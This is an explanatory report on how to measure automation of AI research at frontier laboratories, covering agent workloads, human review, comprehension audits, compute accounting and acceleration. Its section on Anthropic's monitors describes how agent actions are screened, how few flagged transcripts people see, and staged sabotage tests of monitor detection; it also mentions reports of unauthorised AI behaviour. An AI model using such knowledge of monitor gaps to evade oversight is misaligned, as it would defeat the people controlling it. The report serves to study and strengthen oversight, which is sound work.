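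OpenAI also used an AI classifier to sort its coding agents' output, measured in tokens (small pieces of text), into Epoch AI's categories. In January 2026 most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share. This is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because choosing between two projects may take one sentence, while the code for either may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set its priorities and judge which results to pursue, so the data fit the human-directed scenario.

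A third measurement compares the working time of agents and people. In mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human labour, whereas before June agents had worked fewer hours than people. Agents therefore accounted for 76 per cent of the hours worked in mid-August, but this isn't their share of the research, because their hours include failed attempts and work that a person would never have started. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly argues that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI delegates to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The number of experiments per active researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown a great deal too.

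### Are agents getting better at OpenAI's real work?

OpenAI reports that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam reads the same chart as showing that the 80 per cent time horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks stayed roughly flat at about 15 minutes.

Both descriptions could be accurate. The figures in the table are invented, but they follow the kind of curve that METR fits to its results. In both columns, agents complete 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks, but in the second their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

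| Time a person would need | Success rate at first | Success rate later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 41% |

An analyst who looked only at the 80 per cent horizon would find no progress here, even though the 50 per cent horizon would have grown from one hour to four. Success on short tasks might stay flat because agents fail at them for reasons largely unrelated to length, such as an ambiguous request or a missing password. It might also stay flat because researchers have started to delegate harder problems that still take a person only 15 minutes.

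The chart's success rates may be too high for research as a whole. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and these probably include much of the open-ended work on which agents did worst in the shadow evaluations. The chart also relies on an AI classifier to determine whether each task succeeded, and its task lengths are estimates of how long a person would have taken.

Naam's reading matters more for a closed loop than for research that people supervise. A supervising researcher can catch the one short task in five that fails, so AI could lead a growing share of the work without becoming more reliable. A closed loop has no researcher to catch failures. If a project needed ten such tasks in a row, each with an 80 per cent chance of success and no chance to retry, it would succeed about 11 per cent of the time. The real odds are better because agents can often notice a failure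 and try again, but how much better depends on how well they can judge their own work.

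## What do people still decide and check?

The main difference between the human-directed and closed-loop scenarios is who chooses the goals and approves the results, and neither a code share nor an automation index measures this. The decisions and checks still left to people are much better evidence of which scenario a laboratory is in, even though they may take only a few hours a week.

For now, Anthropic's researchers use its models mainly as assistants, not as replacements for their own work. METR concluded this in its October 2026 assessment of the company, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions could soon matter more.

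### Recording the human role

Four of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose would help a laboratory track this change. One is how researchers divide their time. AI software would classify the activity on each researcher's screen as research work, such as forming hypotheses and writing code, or as dealing with AI, such as prompting agents and reviewing their output. Chan and colleagues would treat a large shift towards dealing with AI as strong evidence of automation. The time people spend forming hypotheses better distinguishes the scenarios, because in a closed loop AI would take over that work too.

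Time logs miss ideas people have on the way home, and they don't show how hard a reviewer is concentrating. They also need to be read alongside output. If a researcher spends ten hours a week reviewing agents' code, the log will look the same whether there are 2,000 lines to review, which allows 18 seconds per line, or 10,000, which allows under four.

Chan and colleagues suggest a short survey for high-stakes decisions, such as launching a large training run, dividing chips among teams or releasing a model. A laboratory could attach it to the form staff already use to sign off on these decisions. Respondents would tick what AI had done: proposed the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, raised a risk that changed the decision, or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. They would also rate how crucial AI had been and describe how it was overseen.

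The answers are subjective, and researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. The survey should still detect AI influence on decisions that a record of signatures would miss. If an AI system proposes three training runs and a director picks one, the director makes the decision, but only from options the AI chose. A laboratory could therefore get much closer to the closed loop while a person still approved every decision.

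A permission list states which actions agents may take and what human approval each needs. It might cover changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models and accessing sensitive data. It could give earlier warning than the other three measures, since a laboratory that follows its own rules has to change the list before agents can start large training runs without human approval. The entries have to be specific, because "start a training run" could mean a ten-minute test or a job that occupies a data centre for months.

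Defect tracking is the most direct check on whether human review works. The laboratory would randomly sample AI's output, including code, data analyses and logs of how agents monitored training runs. For each item, it would record who reviewed it, how closely, and with how much help from AI, along with any defects, their severity and when they were found. If defects become more common while the level of review stays the same, the work probably needs more oversight.

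Defect rates are hard to compare across levels of review. People review the riskiest work most closely, and closer review finds more defects, so closely reviewed code could appear to be worse. A laboratory could avoid this by giving a random sample of lightly reviewed work a second, thorough review. Chan and colleagues expect defect tracking to take the most effort of their oversight metrics. They consider the other three measures described here the most feasible for companies to start with.

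### Human review as a bottleneck

Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that human review would become the bottleneck in AI development if people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. The Next Web reported that review was already the constraint inside the company. Anthropic's agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, according to a company study covered in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Setting up, directing and supervising AI made up 22 per cent of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10 per cent the previous autumn.

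An agent that never had to wait could finish the same session in a fifth of the time. Some of the waiting may happen only because people run several agents at once and leave most of them idle. Even so, a company competing to release the next model has a strong incentive to require fewer approvals or give them faster.

The best public evidence on how review changes as code volume grows comes from open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* compares early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. Regular contributors submitted a median of 2.8 times as much code in the later period. The table excludes accounts that submit pull requests in bulk, and its two middle rows are calculated from the paper's monthly totals.

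| Merged pull requests | March 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share reviewed by another person | 78% | 79% | 71% |
| Lines changed per reviewed pull request | 371 | 603 | 772 |
| Reviewers' comments per reviewed pull request | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines | 3.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

People still review most pull requests, but they leave less than half as many comments per line as before. This is mostly because pull requests have grown longer, by at least 60 per cent. The number of comments on each one also fell, by about a quarter.

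The gap between 79 and 71 per cent is weaker evidence, because it disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors instead of their number of pull requests. Many pull requests with no detected AI probably contain some, since the detection methods miss a lot of it. This could explain why comments have declined in both groups.

The 42 bulk accounts, each of which merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, are more worrying. Their share of merged pull requests rose from 5 to 15 per cent. People reviewed about half of their submissions in early 2024 but only 20 per cent in June 2026. In projects active throughout, however, the June figure was 44 per cent, so much of the fall comes from a change in which projects the data cover. The researchers identified these accounts by volume alone and don't know how many use AI.

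Fewer comments don't prove that reviewers understand less. AI reviewers may now catch the small mistakes that people used to point out, and the line counts include files that other software generated. Frontier laboratories may also review their private code differently.

### Examining people instead of code

The paper's main proposal is a comprehension audit, which tests understanding directly. Independent auditors pick a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it for up to about 90 minutes. The team gets little notice and may use AI during the meeting to find and display files, but not to produce answers.

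At least one person has to understand each important part of the work. The standard is strictest for the design, the behaviour of the code and the reasons for changes along the way. The team also needs good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because often no one in the field can.

A fictional example in the paper shows how an audit could find a problem that review statistics would miss. A team has built software that tests many training settings and automatically passes the best model to other teams. Agents wrote about 70 per cent of the code, and a colleague reviewed every pull request. The team leader describes the design well and says that the software excludes any run that stops early. But when a contributor is asked to show where the code does this, they find that it replaces the missing scores with the median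 from completed runs. The software could therefore select an unfinished run as the best, and nobody at the meeting knows whether it has.

The team fails, and the laboratory has to pause any release that depends on the software until the team has fixed the fault and shown that it understands the code. After repeated failures, a whole unit would lose its authority to release anything. Poor scientific judgement alone isn't grounds for failing. In another example, an engineer passes even though he can't justify throwing out an odd result, because he understands what he did and can discuss the problem.

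Auditors can't examine everything, so the scheme relies on sampling. If a fraction f of all the work would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is

chance = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, auditing 17 randomly chosen pieces gives a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, but if only one piece in twenty would fail, it takes 90. The method is therefore much better suited to finding a widespread loss of understanding than to finding one team that has lost track of a critical system. Auditors could improve those odds by also choosing work that looks risky, such as work from a team whose output has tripled while reviewers' comments have dwindled.

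No frontier laboratory has piloted the audits. The researchers estimate that a trial of 22 audits would take two auditors three months and use about 150 hours of staff time, excluding time spent setting up access. That is little time for a frontier company. Auditors who depend on the company for money or access may hesitate to fail anyone, and teams may cram for the audits. A pass would also be weak evidence of who had set the direction, since a team can fully understand an experiment that an agent proposed.

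### No agreed limits

The same paper criticizes Anthropic and OpenAI for not specifying a level at which their published automation metrics would trigger limits on development. It similarly criticizes Chan and colleagues' catalogue for not specifying what reading would mean that automation had gone too far. Without such thresholds, a laboratory could publish worse figures every quarter and continue development unchanged.

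Good limits are hard to choose. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that the paper cites, one warned that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the underlying risk of an intelligence explosion. The paper sets no threshold for its own statistics on code review, which is partly why it proposes an exam that people can fail. But even a somewhat arbitrary limit would help if a laboratory announced it in advance, because a bad result would then be harder to explain away. For example, the laboratory could commit to withdrawing agents' permission to merge code if thorough second reviews found serious defects in more than 1 per cent of their changes.

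### What Anthropic's monitors catch

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how it controls its agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, Mint reports. A monitor screened every action, usually within seconds, before the agent carried it out. It blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000.

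A separate system analyses agents' work afterwards, partly to catch problems that develop gradually across several agents. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person.

A billion decisions a month is about 370 per second, so only software could screen them all. It is reassuring that the monitors check every action on the platform before it happens, because they can then prevent damage as well as record it. But people see only about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, so their control depends mostly on how well they have designed and tested the monitors.

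The rate of blocked actions is not enough to judge that. It could be low because agents rarely try anything forbidden or because the monitor misses most of what they try. Staged sabotage, another of Chan and colleagues' metrics, would help distinguish the two. The laboratory tells an agent to misbehave and counts how often the monitor detects it. The 50 weekly escalations could also mislead. If they reflect how many cases staff have time to read, the number could stay at 50 while serious incidents became more common.

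Case reports would make these totals easier to interpret. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that, the day before Anthropic published its figures, OpenAI said it would regularly report unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI, and released six reports. Reports that explain how staff discovered each incident would help outsiders judge whether monitoring caught it or someone found it by luck.

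Neither kind of disclosure provides much evidence about human direction. A monitor looks for dangerous actions, and an agent can spend a week on a pointless experiment without taking any. The totals would also be the same whether people or other agents had assigned the 30,000 agents their work.

### Approval on paper

All of these measures can mislead if people approve work without examining it. *Comprehension Audits* quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described stages of AI adoption and placed Anthropic at the third, where people step in only in exceptional cases. He said Anthropic was moving towards the next stage, where Claude starts most of the agents itself. A company could reach that stage and still require a human signature on every release.

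The number of approvals is a poor guide to how closely people are paying attention. New users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users with around 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But the experienced users interrupt it more often, at 9 per cent of steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may have stopped approving routine steps and started watching for steps where they need to intervene. These users are Anthropic's customers, who may behave differently from its researchers.

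Written permissions can also differ from practice. Chan and colleagues warn that managers may grant exceptions freely, and they suggest recording notable departures from the default rules. Practice can also be stricter than the rules, as when a team reads code that its agents are allowed to merge on their own. Access logs would be a better source than managers' memories, since the logs could show which training runs agents had started and whether anyone had approved them first.

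Combining the measures makes it much harder to hide approvals given without real review. If an engineer approves 200 of an agent's changes in a day and spends 15 seconds on each, the permission list will show that a person approved every change, but the time log will show only 50 minutes of review. A thorough second review of 20 of those changes, chosen at random, would then show what the engineer had missed.

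## What do computing power, spending and headcount reveal?

Outsiders can find out something about what a laboratory buys and whom it employs, even though they can't watch an engineer approve an agent's changes. Agents need computing power to work, so if they take over research, the laboratory should use more of its chips to run them and spend more on chips relative to salaries. But both changes can also happen without automation, and company accounts often combine the most useful figure with others.

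### How a laboratory divides its chips

Chan and colleagues divide a laboratory's computing power into seven uses. Three are stages of training: pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, then mid-training and post-training, which refine it. The other four are evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment. Internal inference means running existing models for the laboratory's own staff and agents, and external deployment means running them for customers.

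A company's internal inference grows as its business grows, so Chan and colleagues suggest comparing it with the computing power that serves customers. Suppose a company uses 5 units of computing power for its own agents and 30 for customers, a ratio of one to six. If both triple as the company grows, the ratio stays the same. If customer use triples but internal use grows ninefold, the ratio rises to one to two. Agents taking on more of the research would explain that rise, but business growth alone would not.

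The ratio can still mislead, because it can rise without agents doing more work. A company short of chips might limit its customers' use and keep its own agents running, or staff might switch to a larger model that uses more computing power for the same work. Efficiency gains can also let agents do more work without raising the ratio. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A laboratory that improved at the same rate could keep internal inference at a tenth of its computing power and still get 4.6 times as much work from its agents.

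Automated research also uses chips in ways that don't count as inference. An agent might need $20 of inference to plan an experiment that costs $20,000 to run. Even if AI did all the research without people, most of the chips could still go to experiments and training, so no particular level of internal inference shows that AI has taken over the research. A steep rise in internal inference over several quarters would be much better evidence.

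### Anthropic's accounts

The best public data on how a frontier laboratory uses its computing power come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of its initial public offering. The table uses figures from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The third and fourth rows are the outlet's estimates, and the last row is calculated from them.

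| Computing costs | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Training, research and internal use per dollar spent on paying customers | $1.18 | $2.49 |

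The figure in the last row more than doubled in a year, which looks like the signal Chan and colleagues describe. But Anthropic counts internal use together with training and research, so larger training runs could account for the entire increase. The company also says customers want more computing power than it has, which may have held down the cost of serving them.

Spending is also a poor measure of computing power, because prices vary. When demand exceeds the capacity it has reserved, Anthropic buys short-term capacity, which usually costs more per unit. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the company's return to an operating loss in the third quarter to these purchases. Such a jump in spending could reflect a chip shortage as easily as a change in how much of the research is automated.

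Commitments to future spending show even less about automation. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The amount due that year is about four times the annual rate of the company's computing spending in early 2026. This is strong evidence that Anthropic expects to use far more chips, but the same chips can train a model, run research agents or answer customers' questions.

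### The capital share

The capital share compares spending on machines with spending on everything else. Chan and colleagues define it as

capital share = computing costs for research and development / total research and development spending × 100

where the total includes salaries, computing power and other costs. If AI takes over work that people used to do, the laboratory spends more on computing power relative to labour and the capital share rises. But many other changes also affect it. The table starts with a laboratory that spends $700 million on computing power and $300 million on other costs.

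| Change | Computing costs | Other costs | Capital share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $700 million | $300 million | 70% |
| A larger training run doubles the computing bill | $1,400 million | $300 million | 82% |
| Agents costing $100 million replace staff costing $100 million | $800 million | $200 million | 80% |
| Computing power falls to half its price | $350 million | $300 million | 54% |
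| Competition for staff doubles other costs | $700 million | $600 million | 54% |

Replacing a third of the non-computing budget with agents raises the capital share slightly less than a larger training run that automates nothing does. An outsider who knew only the totals could not tell which had happened. Knowing how the laboratory divides its chips would help, because agents increase internal inference, while the larger run increases training.

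Anthropic's published figures give a rough lower limit for its capital share. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, so operating costs were about $17 billion. Serving customers, partner fees and marketing took about $5.5 billion of this. The remaining $11.4 billion covered research and general administration. At least $5.9 billion of that went on computing power, so the capital share was at least 52 per cent. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives at least 57 per cent.

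These calculations treat administration as research, so the true shares are higher by an unknown amount. But research computing grew about fivefold in that year and the larger pool of costs grew slightly faster, so the capital share shows no sign of a big jump. Over roughly the same period, Claude went from writing a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code to writing most of it. Either the company's spending on people and other inputs kept pace with its spending on chips, or growth in administration hid a rise in the capital share. Either way, the capital share seems to be a slow and imprecise measure of automation.

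A high capital share also doesn't mean that AI research could continue without people. A laboratory could spend 99 per cent of its research budget on computing power and still depend on the workers who make chips and build data centres. Chan and colleagues mention the network-adjusted capital share, a broader measure of how far AI research could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain.

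### Thirty thousand agents

Anthropic reports that about 30,000 agents are working on its main internal platform at any one time, but this number is not equivalent to a count of researchers. If all of them worked around the clock, they would work as many hours each week as 126,000 full-time employees. In March, Anthropic's research staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, a much smaller gain than one would expect from that many hours of work.

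One reason is that agents in Anthropic's interactive sessions are waiting for people around 80 per cent of the time. If the 30,000 did the same and the count included idle agents, only about 6,000 would be active at any moment. Another is that the number depends on how people divide the work. In Anthropic's supervision project, nine agents worked a total of 800 hours on a shared research problem, The Next Web reports. A single agent could have worked the same hours in about a month, and Anthropic would have counted one agent instead of nine.

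The computing power those agents use would be a more useful indicator than their number. The project cost about $18,000, or $22.50 for each hour an agent worked. At that rate, 30,000 agents would cost nearly $500 million a month if they worked continuously, or about $100 million if they worked a fifth of the time. Anthropic spent an average of at least $990 million a month on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. One project is a poor guide to what the average agent costs, but the fivefold range shows how hard it is to estimate internal inference from the number of agents alone.

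Anthropic also reported that in one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6 per cent of all its research computing and about 12 per cent of the research computing that AI directed. Ghaffary describes this range of 6 to 12 per cent as the share used for safety monitoring, which is narrower than safety research. The difference matters because a company could use much of its computing to monitor its agents while doing little to make future models safer.

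If the AI-directed computing is part of the total, the two percentages also limit how large that part can be. If AI directed half of all research computing and used 12 per cent of that half for safety work, this would account for the full 6 per cent and leave no safety work in the half that people directed. AI therefore directed at most about half of Anthropic's research computing that week, allowing for rounding. This is a useful check on the claim that AI leads about a quarter of the company's work, although the company measured the two quantities differently.

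A single week is too short to show whether safety research is keeping up with capabilities research. The safety share could fall because a large training run had just started, or rise because a capabilities experiment ended early. It also measures spending rather than results, and some research, such as work on making models follow instructions, could count as either safety or capabilities.

### Estimates from outside

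Analysts have tried to work out how other laboratories use their chips. In 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and just under $2 billion on inference. He used press reports of documents OpenAI had shown to investors, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the cost of research spread over "multiple years". Josh You assumed two years, so he doubled the research figure to $2 billion. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, the total for research and development would have been $6 billion.

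Next, You estimated how much of this went on the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced. For GPT-4.5, he multiplied the likely number of chips (40,000 to 100,000) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price of a chip ($1.50 to $3). The low values give about $130 million, and the high values about $1.2 billion. Even the upper figure is less than a quarter of the research and development total.

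Most of the rest went to experiments and other research. Epoch AI later found that final training runs also used a minority of research computing at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that have disclosed their finances. An outsider who added up the cost of released models would therefore miss most of the computing power that automated researchers might use.

More recent estimates cover total computing power at five laboratories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025, Google DeepMind at 1.6 million and Anthropic at 1.2 million. OpenAI is the easiest to estimate because it has disclosed the electrical power of its computing capacity, which tripled each year to 1.9 gigawatts. The estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million because the laboratory shares chips with the rest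 of Google. Epoch AI's "first-pass guess" was that DeepMind and Meta's frontier laboratory each use about half of their parent company's computing power.

Research took almost three-quarters of OpenAI's computing spending in 2024, but in 2025 the company divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and customers. At Anthropic, the share of computing for training, research and internal use rose from about half to two-thirds between early 2025 and early 2026. Although the periods differ, these shares moved in opposite directions while agents took on more of the coding at both companies. The split between research and customers is therefore weak evidence of automation unless companies report internal inference separately.

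### Why headcount may keep rising

A company whose staff become more productive often has reason to hire more of them, though a laboratory might employ fewer researchers if a few with good AI tools can do the work of many. The Decoder notes that in Anthropic's human-directed scenario, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. That is a claim about how much each person can produce, and it doesn't imply that headcount would fall.

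In the earlier example of a 100-day project, near-instant AI left only 20 days of human work. Each new recruit could then add five times as many projects as before, so the laboratory should want more researchers as long as it has enough chips for their experiments. Once AI can also do the last 20 days, a new recruit adds nothing. Headcount could therefore rise throughout the human-directed scenario and start to fall only after a laboratory had entered the closed loop.

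Anthropic's recent growth fits the first part of this pattern. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that its engineers contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that its revenue per employee over the previous year was $6.6 million, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. Dividing its revenue by these figures suggests that it had roughly 5,300 employees, more than twice as many as the year before. This total includes sales and support staff, whom a company with rapidly growing revenue would need anyway. The rise in revenue per employee mainly shows that customers bought much more, and is weak evidence about research.

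Hiring data are more useful when they separate researchers from other staff. Chan and colleagues recommend leaving out business staff, legal staff and people who build products on top of existing models, and counting each research team separately. A laboratory that kept adding to its safety team while its pre-training team shrank might have automated much of pre-training, or it might only have changed its priorities. Job adverts could also show changes in whom a laboratory wants to hire, such as fewer junior engineers and more people to direct research.

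Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking how much performance varies among researchers. If AI makes the people who use it best far more productive than their colleagues, the gap between them should widen before total headcount changes. A laboratory could compare researchers' salaries, the amount of code they submit or the computing power it gives them. None of these reliably measures research quality, but it would be worth knowing if a few researchers received a growing share of the chips, because fewer people would also control the work.

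### What outsiders can work out

| Measure | Evidence available to outsiders | Quality of an outside estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total computing power | Power disclosures, data-centre records, financial filings | Fair to good |
| Research compared with customers | Company accounts, leaked investor documents | Good for Anthropic, fair for OpenAI, poor for Google and Meta |
| Internal inference | Scattered company statements | Very poor |
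| Capital share | Company accounts | A rough lower limit for Anthropic |
| Number of agents and safety share | Company statements | No independent estimate |
| Number of researchers | LinkedIn profiles, job adverts | Fair for large changes |

Data-centre records are good evidence of how many chips a laboratory has, but satellite images of a building can't show whether those chips are training a model or running thousands of research agents. Job adverts show whom a company hopes to hire, but they may stay online after it has filled the post or changed its plans. In 2024, many companies stopped disclosing how much computing power they use for pre-training, as Chan and colleagues note, although the European Union's AI Act now requires some disclosure.

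Even if a laboratory published how much computing power it used for internal inference, it could make the figure much larger or smaller by changing what it counted as inference. Epoch AI points out that training compute is hard to define when a large model generates training data for a smaller one. That work is inference for the large model and part of training for the smaller one. Reinforcement learning makes the two even harder to separate, because the model has to produce many attempts before it can learn from their scores.

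Suppose a laboratory uses 10 units of computing power to run its own agents and 30 to serve customers, so the ratio of internal inference to customer use is a third. If 6 of the 10 units produce training data and the laboratory reports them as training, the ratio falls to 13 per cent. If it instead counts all 10 as inference, along with 15 units used for reinforcement-learning attempts, the ratio rises to 83 per cent. The chips do the same work in all three cases, and each way of classifying it is defensible.

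Companies may have financial reasons to categorize their spending in a particular way. A laboratory that uses the same chips for all its work can make its sales look more profitable by assigning more of the chips' cost to research. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides these shared costs, according to Tom's Hardware. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a change in the research share reflects a change in the work or in the accounting, though the company may be dividing the costs fairly.

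Chan and colleagues suggest that one program could label every job on a laboratory's computers and another could sort the logs of its internal agents. They also propose that companies report the most sensitive results confidentially to governments. A laboratory could keep the labels comparable over time by listing synthetic data and reinforcement learning separately, and by recalculating earlier quarters whenever it changed a definition.

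## Is AI progress itself speeding up because of AI?

Neither faster researchers nor more chips guarantee faster progress, so it helps to measure directly how quickly models improve. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

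In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated much larger gains in their own productivity, up to twelvefold with the company's newest model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considers these polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers. Even if staff were twelve times as productive, AI progress could speed up by much less.

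### Converting uplift into acceleration

Suppose research output depends on labour and computing power, each with an exponent of 0.5. If the supply of chips stays the same, four times the labour gives 4^0.5, or twice the output. The gain is smaller if labour is a poor substitute for chips. With equal weights on the two,

output = [0.5·L^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.5·K^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where L and K are labour and computing power as multiples of their starting levels, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. At σ = 0.5, four times the labour gives 1.6 times the output. The table keeps K at 1. Its figures are illustrations, not estimates for any laboratory.

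| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with 4 times the labour | Output with 40 times the labour | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.95 | 2 |
| 1 (exponents of 0.5) | 2 | 6.3 | none |
| 2.58 | 2.3 | 15 | none |

Overall progress speeds up by less still, because part of it comes from larger training runs.

Anthropic thinks its staff's fourfold productivity uplift made progress less than twice as fast. In the system card for Mythos Preview, it estimated that doubling the pace would take an uplift about ten times larger. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, contrasts this with an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that a fourfold uplift would make progress about 1.75 times as fast.

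These estimates differ more than they appear to. If progress rises as a fixed power of uplift, Greenblatt's figure implies an exponent of about 0.4, and an uplift of less than 6 would double the pace. Anthropic's figure implies an exponent of about 0.19, so a fourfold uplift would make progress only 1.3 times as fast. With an uplift of 12, progress would be 2.7 times as fast using Greenblatt's conversion and 1.6 times as fast using Anthropic's. METR's estimate of about 2 falls between them, but the polls are too unreliable to show which conversion is better.

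### Could a shortage of chips stop the loop?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the laboratories responded by buying far more chips per researcher, they can probably substitute chips for researchers. The main model gives σ = 2.58, which makes chips and labour good substitutes.

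Whitfill and Wu's alternative model counts experiments instead of chips. It assumes that researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, so each test needs more compute as models grow. The estimate of σ then falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

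The data are too limited to distinguish between the models. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing. They assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Epoch AI's estimate that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments casts doubt on that ratio. Cunningham and colleagues suggest gathering better evidence cheaply by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

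Arguments for a self-reinforcing loop usually start with AI that can do all of AI research. Eth and Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such systems could quickly develop better ones, which would develop better ones still. They think this feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. They also doubt that the cost of experiments would stop the loop, because better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient.

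The strength of that reply depends on the size of the models researchers have to test. If they can learn enough from models of a fixed size, algorithms that halve the computing power needed to train those models allow twice as many experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms increase the effective computing power for experiments and for the final training run in the same proportion. So if experiments have to be close in size to the newest model, the laboratory ends up with a better model but can run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

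Even with plenty of chips, the pace of AI research depends on how AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. More efficient AI does more research on the same chips, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If people still have to choose the experiments, having ten times as many agents may speed up research less than having one agent that can choose experiments well.

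### The slope of the capability index

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd explains that Epoch AI combines 37 benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. The index scores models on a common scale even when some of the tests have become too easy for them. Progress on this scale is steady if the best score rises by the same number of points every year, and it is accelerating if the yearly gain grows.

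According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, capabilities grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, some 90 per cent faster than before. AI is unlikely to have caused much of this acceleration, because Anthropic didn't release Claude Code until February 2025, and before then Claude wrote only a few per cent of the company's merged code.

Since then the public trend has been fairly steady. On Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

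That steadiness is central to a dispute over whether a runaway loop has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". ETV Bharat reports that he called for AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The same month, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam accepted that AI was already helping to improve itself but argued that a sudden explosion was not in sight. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam saw no sign yet that progress had sped up.

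An index that gains 15 points every year reaches a record level each year without accelerating. Impressive new abilities are therefore weak evidence against Naam's view. But Amodei's case for slowing down doesn't depend on acceleration, since safety work could fall behind even if capabilities kept growing at their present rate.

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index from public and internal tests. Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored well above the earlier trend on this version, but the size of the acceleration depends on which model the new trend starts with. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a factor of 1.9) if the new trend starts with Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year (a factor of 4.3) if it starts with Opus 4.6.

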